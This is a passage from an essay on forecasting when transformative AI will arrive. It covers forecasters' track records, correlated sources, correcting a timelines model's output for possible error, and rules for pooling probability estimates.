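The participants were close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the actual revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many of them reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

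This doesn't show that the survey's participants were better forecasters than the people in the tournament. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and they did so after ChatGPT had made the pace of progress obvious. They also found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually likely to expect fast progress, and progress that year was fast.

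FrontierMath allows a fairer comparison. In August 2025, Todd forecast as a member of the LEAP panel that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI Digest participants had forecast 40% by the end of 2025, and were almost exactly right. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. The panel underestimated the pace on other measures too. Its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

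According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This matters for TAI, which depends on such effects. A forecaster could have badly underestimated how fast AI's mathematical ability and revenue would grow, and still be right that AI will take a long time to change the world.

### From next year's benchmarks to 2040

A forecaster's good short-range record is a reason to trust their long-range date only if people with other dates would have made different short-range forecasts. Suppose people who expect HLMI before 2030 gave a 30% probability to the benchmark score that occurred, and people who expect it later gave 27%. That result favours the early dates by a factor of only 1.1, and five independent results like it would favour them by a factor of only about 1.7.

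Epoch AI split the participants in the AI Digest survey into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* rightly used the word "naively" for the step from accurate benchmark forecasts to the participants' median of 2030, because the same evidence also fits the participants who expected HLMI in 2045.

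The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament and views about catastrophic risks by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about dates, because it concerns risk rather than timing. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for a milestone called "advanced AI" was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters also underestimated AI more than the experts did over the following three years, which is some reason to discount their 2060 date. By spring 2026, superforecasters on LEAP had a slightly earlier median than experts, although for a different milestone.

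Hadshar also found signs that the long-range answers were not well thought out. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that TAI would arrive by 2070, with TAI defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. When asked simply about growth above 15% by 2100, they gave 3%. Experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so these answers break the No Drop rule. Some participants must have contradicted themselves, because if everyone in a group gives at least as high a probability for the later date as for the earlier one, the group's median is at least as high for the later date too.

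Even a long run of accurate forecasts can mislead. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The forecasts looked remarkably good when Alexander checked them after ChatGPT's release. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write high-school history essays in 2023.

Then Alexander checked the 2022 survey, which had asked the same questions of researchers chosen in the same way. Nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later. The researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had already reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

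Alexander's explanation is that people give whatever waiting time sounds reasonable. In 2016, tasks that seemed moderately hard felt five to ten years away, which happened to be about right. Similar tasks still felt five to ten years away in 2022, when they were months away or already done. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved later by three years, about half as much as if respondents had just repeated the same waiting time. Someone who judged the researchers only on their 2016 forecasts would have trusted their 2022 forecasts, which were years too late for these tasks.

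Track records are most useful for correcting a known bias. Researchers, superforecasters and LEAP panelists have all underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve since 2022, so a forecaster can reasonably treat their dates for ability milestones as somewhat late, though how late is a matter of judgment. The records give much less reason to change a forecast of economic transformation, because the main error there was about the revenue of a few companies, which is still far from an industrial revolution.

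### Ten people and one source

Suppose a forecaster starts from the base rate of 3.4% and hears a well-informed person predict TAI in the early 2030s. The forecaster decides that this person would be twice as likely to hold that view if TAI arrives before 2040 as if it doesn't. That raises the probability to 6.6%. Over the next month, nine more people say the same thing. Doubling the odds for each of the ten people multiplies them by 1,024 and gives a probability of 97%.

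If all nine got their date from the first person, the right answer is still 6.6%. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a short essay posted on LessWrong, warns that this may be close to what actually happens. Many people report a date for AGI but few have worked one out, so a whole community's beliefs might come from the same ten or so people. Everyone then becomes too confident, because they keep hearing the same view and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

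In practice people usually share only part of their evidence. If n people make forecasts with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of those errors is ρ, then averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. Here are the results for ten people, and for as many as LEAP's 264 returning participants:

| Correlation between errors | Ten people are worth | 264 people are worth |
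|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 264 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of their forecasts is no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for TAI forecasts, but it can't be small, since forecasters all watch the same few companies and read the same few reports.

The November 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project show why agreement among forecasters can be weak evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Until then Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues all expected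 one in 2027. It was reasonable for them to react to important news, but if METR's estimate is wrong, all their forecasts are wrong too, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single forecast.

Different methods can share evidence too. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent, and argue that their shared move towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. But the people using these methods have all been responding to the same AI systems and to each other. Hadshar notes that teams in the 2022 tournament cited other people's opinions as reasons for both earlier and later dates. During the tournament's discussions, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. They may have learned from each other, but their final answers were less independent than their initial ones.

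Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks when their reasons conflict. In an earlier LEAP wave, experts and superforecasters gave central forecasts for 2030 that were statistically indistinguishable. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found deep disagreements in their written explanations. Some thought that the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues dramatically without any growth in staff. If the bubble bursts, the second group's reasoning will have been wrong, and its agreement with the first group will have been partly a coincidence.

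You can find out how many sources there really are by asking each person where their number came from. The essay on deference gives some model answers. One person might have put their own inputs into Bio Anchors after half an hour's thought, without being sure they accept its assumptions. Another might be using Ajeya Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most. A third might have no view of their own and no idea whom to trust, which is also worth knowing.

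It also helps to ask yourself when you last changed your number and why, whose change of mind would change yours, and what you would have said before you heard anyone else's date. If you can't answer the last question, you're probably repeating someone else's number, even if you no longer remember whose it was.

Suppose ten colleagues all have medians in the early 2030s. Four say they follow Kokotajlo, three read *AI 2027*, and two used the AI Futures Model with its default inputs, so nine of them rely on the same small group of forecasters. The tenth built a model from METR's time horizons, which that group also uses, so the ten medians come from at most two sources, which overlap.

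Someone who defers to a model can still add information about its quality. If they check its code or test its assumptions before adopting its date, they give others a reason to trust it more, as titotal gave them a reason to trust the AI 2027 model less. But counting their date alongside the model's would still count the same calculation twice.

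## Adjust a model's output for what it leaves out

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of transformative AI before 2040. They run a timelines model with inputs that seem reasonable to them, and it gives 90%. They can't find a mistake in the model, but they don't believe the answer. Should they move towards 90%, or keep their own number and distrust the model?

The 40% may come more from habit than from evidence, and the model may leave out wars or contain an undiscovered bug. How much the person should change their estimate depends on how likely the model is to be sound and on what they would believe if they learned it wasn't.

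### The model-error formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Since the report's authors could have made a mistake, a reader should use

P(X) = P(X | model sound) · P(sound) + P(X | model unsound) · P(unsound),

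where X is the event and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the reader sees a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The answer is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues thought the correction mattered mainly for extreme probabilities, because a tiny chance of error might only change 10% to 10.001%. With timelines models, the chance of a serious error is closer to one in four than one in a thousand, so the correction can be large even for a middling probability. It can also greatly raise a very low one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten steps to get 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043. A reader who thinks their method has a 10% chance of being flawed, and would put the probability at 20% if it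 is, should believe 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%, six times as high.

No model of AI progress is exactly right, so a sound model need not be exact. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts what matters as precisely as the question requires. A model whose dates are off by two years could be adequate for a 2040 deadline but useless for a 2028 one.

They estimate P(sound) by splitting it into three factors: the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct. For the AI Futures Model, the theory includes the idea that effective compute determines what AI can do. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines this "seems increasingly fraught". The model's growth rates and feedback loops belong to the second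 factor, which is where Bio Anchors failed.

Calculation errors are more common than most people expect. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply mistakes in 1–2% of drug doses, a check of two leading journals that found flaws in about 11% of statistical results, and audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets. Timelines models have had errors too. In August the AI Futures Project removed an approximation that would have made its predicted dates too early. Someone who gives the theory a 90% chance of being sound, the model 88% and the code 95% has a 75% chance that all three are sound.

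### Halstead's adjustment

Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, used his own judgment to adjust its output. With his inputs, the August version gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

Some of the omissions he listed were reasons to expect earlier dates. In preliminary tests, a recent AI model already seemed to match expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected more spending on data centres than the forecasting model's inputs implied. Others were reasons to expect later dates. Problems with alignment and sound reasoning might hold back AI's coding even as its technical skill improves, and he thought unknown problems should also move the median later.

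Halstead did not say how he got from these reasons to ten points. The formula reproduces his figures if he trusts the model 75% and would otherwise say 30% for 2030 and 50% for 2035:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

This breakdown is a reconstruction for illustration, and Halstead may not have thought about it this way at all. Other combinations fit equally well:

| Trust in the model | Fallback for January 2030 | Fallback for January 2035 |
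|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 85% | 3% | 23% |

His trust in the model can't be above 86% if his probability is 60%, because 0.86 × 70% is already more than 60% even if the fallback is zero. So even a ten-point cut implies at least a 14% chance that the model is unsound. His published numbers are consistent with half trusting the model and having a similar view without it, but also with trusting it a lot and otherwise expecting much later dates. Someone in the second position should change their estimate much more if the model turns out to have a serious bug.

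The running example uses the 80% before 2040 from the second line of arithmetic as its model-based input. It switches to the published model because the invented one, which gave 56%, held growth constant and so didn't account for AI speeding up its own development. Halstead's figure is for an Automated Coder by January 2035, and the five years to the end of 2039 allow for the lag before AI changes the world. The 80% is still illustrative. A careful forecaster would multiply by the chance that automated coding leads to TAI in time, add the other routes to TAI, and allow for a deliberate slowdown, which Halstead's forecast assumes won't happen.

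Applying the same correction to the invented model would give 0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 50% = 54.5%, almost no change, because the 50% fallback is close to the model's 56%. The choice between the two models therefore matters more than correcting either one.

For a model output of 90%, the result depends on trust and the fallback like this:

| Trust in the model | Fallback 3.4% | Fallback 20% | Fallback 50% |
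|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 55% | 70% |
| 75% | 68% | 73% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

The 50% fallback stands for what the forecaster would expect from the visible pace of AI progress if nobody had built the model. Using the example's base rate (3.4%) or survey figure (20%) as the fallback would count that figure twice if the forecaster plans to combine both with the model later.

### Lifland and Kokotajlo on the same model

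Halstead's co-authors adjusted the same model differently. According to Lifland and colleagues, these were the three authors' all-things-considered forecasts for an Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming progress as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
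| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed on the earliest plausible dates, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Some of the difference is because each author chose his own inputs.

Lifland lengthened his dates mainly to allow for errors he couldn't name. He had done the same in 2025, when the two versions of the AI 2027 model gave medians of 2027 and December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he said 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate and was glad he had followed his instinct. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model was better tested. He also thought a shortage of data might slow progress a little, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

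Lifland adjusted the other way for the period after the Automated Coder. He expected faster progress than the model predicted because it leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips or automates the wider economy.

Halstead adjusted for the missing chip research inside the simulation. In each run, he capped the time between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with a 25% chance of each. A run that had put the two milestones in 2030 and 2045 would now put the second in 2032, 2035, 2040 or 2045. He also gave every run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case some research steps have to happen one after another. This kind of adjustment is easier to criticise than a ten-point cut, because a reader who disagrees can change one cap and run the simulation again.

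Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model, moving the forecast one month earlier. The agreement between the model's three methods made him slightly more confident in its dates, which means a higher P(sound) in the formula.

Agreement between methods can justify that, but Ord and colleagues point out that another argument reduces the doubt only if it is independent. Suppose each method has a 25% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three methods are flawed is only 1.6%. Now suppose the methods have a 15% chance of sharing a flaw, such as a wrong projection of effective compute, and each has a 12% chance of a flaw of its own. Each method still has about a 25% chance of being flawed, but the chance that all three are flawed rises to 15%.

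Kokotajlo said he guessed the inputs without working out the resulting dates in his head. That gives some protection against steering the methods towards one answer, but someone who feels that coding automation is close will probably find fast trends and low requirements plausible in every method. A better test would have a different person choose the inputs for each method, without seeing the others' inputs until all three had finished.

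As another check, he compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Kokotajlo took 75% to imply an Automated Coder in mid-2027 and 60% to imply one in early 2028. This comparison is better evidence than a third set of guesses because it uses things that have happened. But the estimated pace depends on how one averages the predictions. In the original grading, averages over categories gave 58–66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. The comparison also relies on a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, so a mistake about how much progress an Automated Coder requires would affect this check too.

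### The November surprise

Three months later, METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic led all of them to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Since an Automated Coder can't come later than that, their new view implies a median for the coder of 2027 at the latest, at least one year before Halstead's August median and two years before Lifland's. Kokotajlo, who had adjusted least, needed to change his forecast least. Lifland's 2025 adjustment no longer looks good either. If the new forecast is right, December 2028 was already too late for a superhuman coder, and 2030 was even further off.

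This is a judgment by the same forecasters, not an outcome, so it doesn't prove that the August adjustments were mistakes. But it removes the main evidence for habitually adding time. In August, Lifland could point to an occasion when lengthening his dates had seemed to work, but by November that decision looked like an error.

The news should also have lowered trust in the model. Lifland and colleagues report that even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, which is what they think METR's estimate implies. Suppose someone trusted the model 75% in August and thought such a speed-up had a 20% chance if the model was unsound. Their trust should fall to

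(0.75 × 0.04) / (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 37.5%.

The model lost credibility because AI seemed to be progressing faster than it allowed. Anyone who responded by moving their predicted dates later would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A forecaster can also trust some parts of a model more than others. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who forecast late dates usually doubt the next step, from AI that does AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress elsewhere may depend on data that is hard to collect. If that doubt was justified before METR's report, it still is. This argument seems correct, and it applies even more to TAI, which needs further steps that the AI Futures Model doesn't cover.

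### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky had relied heavily on a model he didn't fully believe. His 2021 forecasts are history now, but he published both the inputs and his reasons for departing from them, which few forecasters have done. The table combines the summary by Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, with the ranges he gave in a companion essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*:

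| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Range he could sympathise with | 10–50% | 25–75% | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors assumes that developers will train TAI by brute-force trial and error and that computing power is the only serious obstacle, and he expected neither to be true. He contrasted it with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out obvious influences on when TAI will arrive, so he didn't think it could identify the most likely year.

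He thought he could still use the model to see which probabilities would be hard to defend. According to the model, by 2060 developers would be able to afford the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He would therefore be at least mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by then. On most topics he translates mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but here he went down to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

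A bound's reliability depends on which inputs it uses. The lower bound for 2060 only requires computing power to become plentiful within four decades, so faster growth makes it safer. The upper bound of 50% for 2036 relied partly on computing power still being scarce then. From 2020 to 2036, the gap between the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected and the growth Epoch AI measured would compound to a factor of about 40 million. The model's largest error was therefore in the input that this upper bound needed. Cotra had considered anything from 2% to 45% defensible for 2036.

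In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco complained that Karnofsky never explained how he got from his sources to his numbers. They fitted probability curves to the survey, Bio Anchors and the base rates, and combined them in several ways. The results for 2060 ranged from 11% to 42%, all below his 50%, but they still found his forecast reasonable. Their curves used only the figures for 2036 and 2100, so they were less accurate in between, and the original estimates for 2060 from the survey and Bio Anchors were about 50%.

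Simon and Vasco also calculated weights for the three sources, giving more to those with narrower curves: 65% for Bio Anchors, 30% for the survey and 5% for the base rates. A narrow curve deserves more weight only if it reflects accuracy. The Bio Anchors curve was narrow partly because Cotra used single values for uncertain inputs, so in this case the method gave more weight to overconfidence.

Their complaint was justified. The survey and Bio Anchors both give about 50% around 2060, as does Karnofsky, so he seems to have given the base rates no weight there. For 2100 the two average 75%, and lowering that to Karnofsky's two thirds requires a weight of about 15% on the base rates. He used the base rates to judge the burden of proof, and may never have averaged them with anything. But a reader who thinks he gave them too little influence can't tell which number to change.

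### Formulas against expert judgment

Research in other fields mostly supports trusting the model. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple formulas at tasks such as predicting which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only a few.

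A formula can be more accurate than an expert even when it is built only from that expert's judgments. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula for each of 29 clinicians that imitated how they diagnosed patients from personality tests. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula avoids the errors people make by weighing the same evidence differently from one case to the next.

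Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs. Meehl worried that experts would find such exceptions too often. For a timelines model, a treaty that halts large training runs would be an exception, but a feeling that 2028 is too soon would not.

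The closest parallel to adjusting a timelines model is adjusting a sales forecast. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could change a statistical system's output. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help most, probably because planners made them when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion. Small changes often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast also tended to help more than raising it, since planners were often too optimistic about sales.

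These findings apply only partly to timelines models. Meehl's formulas had been tested on many cases with known outcomes, and the planners saw every month how their changes had turned out. Nobody has scored a timelines model on the arrival of TAI. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky notes a similar difference: election forecasters can check how well polls predicted earlier elections, but he had no comparable set of past forecasts and had to rely more on intuition and guesswork. Many of a timelines model's inputs are also judgments, so preferring its output to a person's belief often means preferring one set of judgments to another.

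Goldberg's result applies best here because it concerns formulas built from judgment. Calculating a date from one's beliefs about growth rates and requirements is likely to be more consistent than guessing the date directly. But a formula removes only inconsistency, so if a forecaster misjudges the pace of progress, the result will reflect that error.

The sales forecasts give some reason to avoid small, vague adjustments. Kokotajlo's shift of one month is tiny compared with an 80% range of more than three years, and no evidence could show whether it helped. Lifland's point about data is better, because someone could add data to the model and see how much the date changes. The bias towards higher sales has no obvious equivalent in TAI forecasts, since people can want TAI to be near or far for many reasons.

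### Doubt in both directions

Many people go back to their earlier beliefs once they accept that a model could be wrong. Astral Codex Ten calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. People reason that because the model is uncertain, they can keep assuming that TAI is far away and everything will be fine. That assumption needs evidence too. In the formula, it means setting P(X | model unsound) close to zero, but a flaw in an argument for early TAI isn't evidence that TAI will come late. Even a value of zero doesn't justify going back to the earlier belief, because someone with 75% trust in a model that gives 90% should still put the probability at 67.5%.

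Doubt about a model usually widens the forecast at both ends. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of TAI before 2030 and 95% before 2045, while a fallback forecast gives 20% and 55% for the same dates. Putting 75% weight on the model and 25% on the fallback raises the 2030 figure to 6.5% and lowers the 2045 figure to 85%. Bio Anchors shows why the early end matters. A reader in 2020 who doubted it could reasonably have given early dates more probability than it did.

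When a model's median is only a year or two away, as in August 2026, correcting an unknown mistake could move the date earlier by at most a year or two, but later by decades. That is a reasonable argument for Lifland's long tail. It doesn't justify adding years to every model's forecast, which would have made Bio Anchors even less accurate.

The recent record also counts against such a rule, at least for AI's abilities, which most forecasters have underestimated. Even Todd's projections for the end of 2026, which assumed that trends would continue, were too low. Company leaders were the main exception in Todd's comparison, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

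Suppose the person with a credence of 40% and a model that gives 90% would say 20% without the model. Their 40% then implies that they trust the model only 29%, because 0.29 × 90% + 0.71 × 20% is about 40%. They should be able to explain why they trust it so little, such as by identifying an input they think is wrong or a necessary step that the model omits. If they can, they should change the model and run it again, and they may then need to move their own number less. If they only have a sense that 90% is too high, 29% is hard to defend. Their number should be 55% if they trust the model 50%, and 73% if they trust it 75%.

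## Combine the estimates into one probability

The forecaster in the running example now has three probabilities for TAI before 2040: 3.4% from the base rate, 80% from a corrected timelines model and 20% from a survey. To combine them, the forecaster has to choose a kind of average and how much weight to give each probability. The choices worked through below give results from 25% to 48%.

### The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds

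A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If source i gives the probability pᵢ and gets the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The geometric mean of odds does the averaging on odds, o = p/(1 − p). You raise each source's odds to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and turn the pooled odds back into a probability:

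o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and p = o/(1 + o).

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Suppose one forecaster says 1%, another says 60%, and both get equal weight. The linear pool is 30.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1.5, so the geometric mean of the odds is √(1.5/99) = 0.123, which is a probability of about 11%. If the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only to 30.0%, but the probability from the geometric mean falls to 1.2%. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually differ by less than three percentage points.

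### When each rule fits

The linear pool is correct when one of several accounts is right and you don't know which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge". The answer has a 30% chance of being yes if the question means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%. Someone who thinks that one of several timelines models is roughly right can likewise weight each model's output by the chance that it is the right one, which is the model-error formula with more terms.

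Forecasters who have seen different evidence can all be right about it. Suppose two people start at 50% and each sees separate evidence that moves them to 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives 94%. No average of 80% and 80% can reach that. If π is the starting probability that both people share, the correct rule for independent evidence is

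combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

The last factor removes the second copy of the starting odds, which both forecasts include.

The geometric mean of odds is more cautious, since two forecasts of 80% combine to 80%. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right if both people have the same evidence, or if their evidence is independent but each overstates its strength by doubling their log-odds. Informed people usually share some but not all of their evidence, and many forecasters use the geometric mean as a compromise then.

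The geometric mean of odds has also done well in practice. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters and found it more accurate than the linear pool. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, it had an average Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122 for the linear pool (lower is better). On both sets of questions, forecasters could learn from earlier results, so the advantage may not carry over to TAI.

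Choosing wrongly between the geometric mean and the linear pool may make little difference. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, using the geometric mean where the linear pool was correct worsened the average log score by only 0.002 bits. Where the evidence was independent and multiplying the odds was correct, the geometric mean worsened the score by 0.070 bits and the linear pool by 0.089. Multiplying the odds where the linear pool was correct worsened it by 0.085 bits.

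### Objections to both

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, objects that the geometric mean of odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. Its example can be applied to dates. Suppose TAI will arrive before 2035, from 2035 to 2039, or in 2040 or later (including never). Three experts each give 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of only about 97%. The chance of TAI before 2040 is 65% if you add the pooled figures for the first two periods, but 67.5% if you add each expert's figures first and then pool them. Averaging the probabilities gives 66.7% either way.

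A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by pooling only cumulative probabilities, one date at a time, and then subtracting to get the probability for each period. The pooled curve never falls as long as none of the experts' curves falls. This method is a convention, and pooling the periods and rescaling them to 100% would give a slightly different answer.

The essay also objects that one unreliable person can have an unlimited effect on the geometric mean of odds. If nine people say 40% and a tenth carelessly says one in a billion, the linear pool gives 36% and the geometric mean of odds gives 8%.

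The linear pool has trouble with outliers in the other direction. One commenter on the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says 10%. The linear pool gives 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter used the same numbers for a case in which the tenth person is right, where the group estimates the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people conclude from the sequence's length that this is extremely unlikely, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. No pooling rule can distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart requires asking the outlier for their reasons.

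The geometric mean of the odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether forecasters update before or after pooling, as long as new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose the forecasters at 1% and 60% both learn something that is four times as likely if TAI arrives before 2040 as if it doesn't. The geometric mean gives 33% in either order. With the linear pool, updating the pooled 30.5% gives 64%, but updating each forecast and then pooling gives 45%.

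Defenders of the linear pool reply that the evidence should change the weights too. If the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing with TAI and a 20% chance without it, the 60% forecaster gave it a 56% chance of appearing and the 1% forecaster about 21%. Changing their equal weights in proportion to those chances, to 73% and 27%, gives 64% again. The reply is sound, but it requires revising the weights every time evidence arrives.

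### Extremizing

An average of forecasts can be too close to the starting probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a model that is easy to apply to loans. Suppose two analysts use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. One has seen two past loans, both of which defaulted, and says 75%. The other has seen one default and one repayment, and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If these were four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and Laplace's rule gives 4/6, or 67%. The average is too low because both forecasts include the 50% starting probability, so it counts twice.

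Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from the starting probability. If b is the starting log-odds, m the average log-odds of the forecasts and d a factor above 1, the extremized log-odds are

b + d(m − b).

Extremizing makes the forecast worse when forecasters share too much information. Suppose both analysts had seen one of the same loans, which must have been a default because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they would have seen three different loans, two of which defaulted, so the right answer would be 3/5, or 60%. This is closer to the starting 50% than the average is, so extremizing would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

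Lichtendahl and colleagues multiply the average shift in evidence by k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of equally well-informed experts and ρ is the correlation between their information. This factor is the number of independent forecasters the group is worth. If everyone has the same information, both ρ and the factor are 1, so the average needs no extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecasts of superforecaster teams, whose members work together, often need little or no extremizing.

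Many published methods extremize forecasts by pushing them away from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues argue for pushing them away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

For TAI, the choice of starting point greatly affects the result. With the weights used below, the geometric mean in the running example is 45%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, gives theoretical support for multiplying the mean's distance from the starting point, in log odds, by about 1.73 for large groups, if each extra forecast adds less information than the one before. This lowers the 45% to 42% if the starting point is 50%, but raises it to 89% if the starting point is the base rate of 3.4%.

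On 899 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing it by Neyman and Roughgarden's method improved the score to 0.111 when forecasts were pushed away from 50%, and to 0.106 when they were pushed away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved Yes. But nobody knew the 36% in advance, and Metaculus forecasters were much more underconfident before 2020 than afterwards. Because TAI forecasters share so much of their information, it is safer not to extremize their forecasts.

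Pooling whole curves raises a similar problem. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that a linear pool of two calibrated forecasts is too spread out. Pooling two calibrated forecasts of TAI's arrival date this way would therefore tend to give too much probability to very early and very late dates.

### Epoch AI's weighted review

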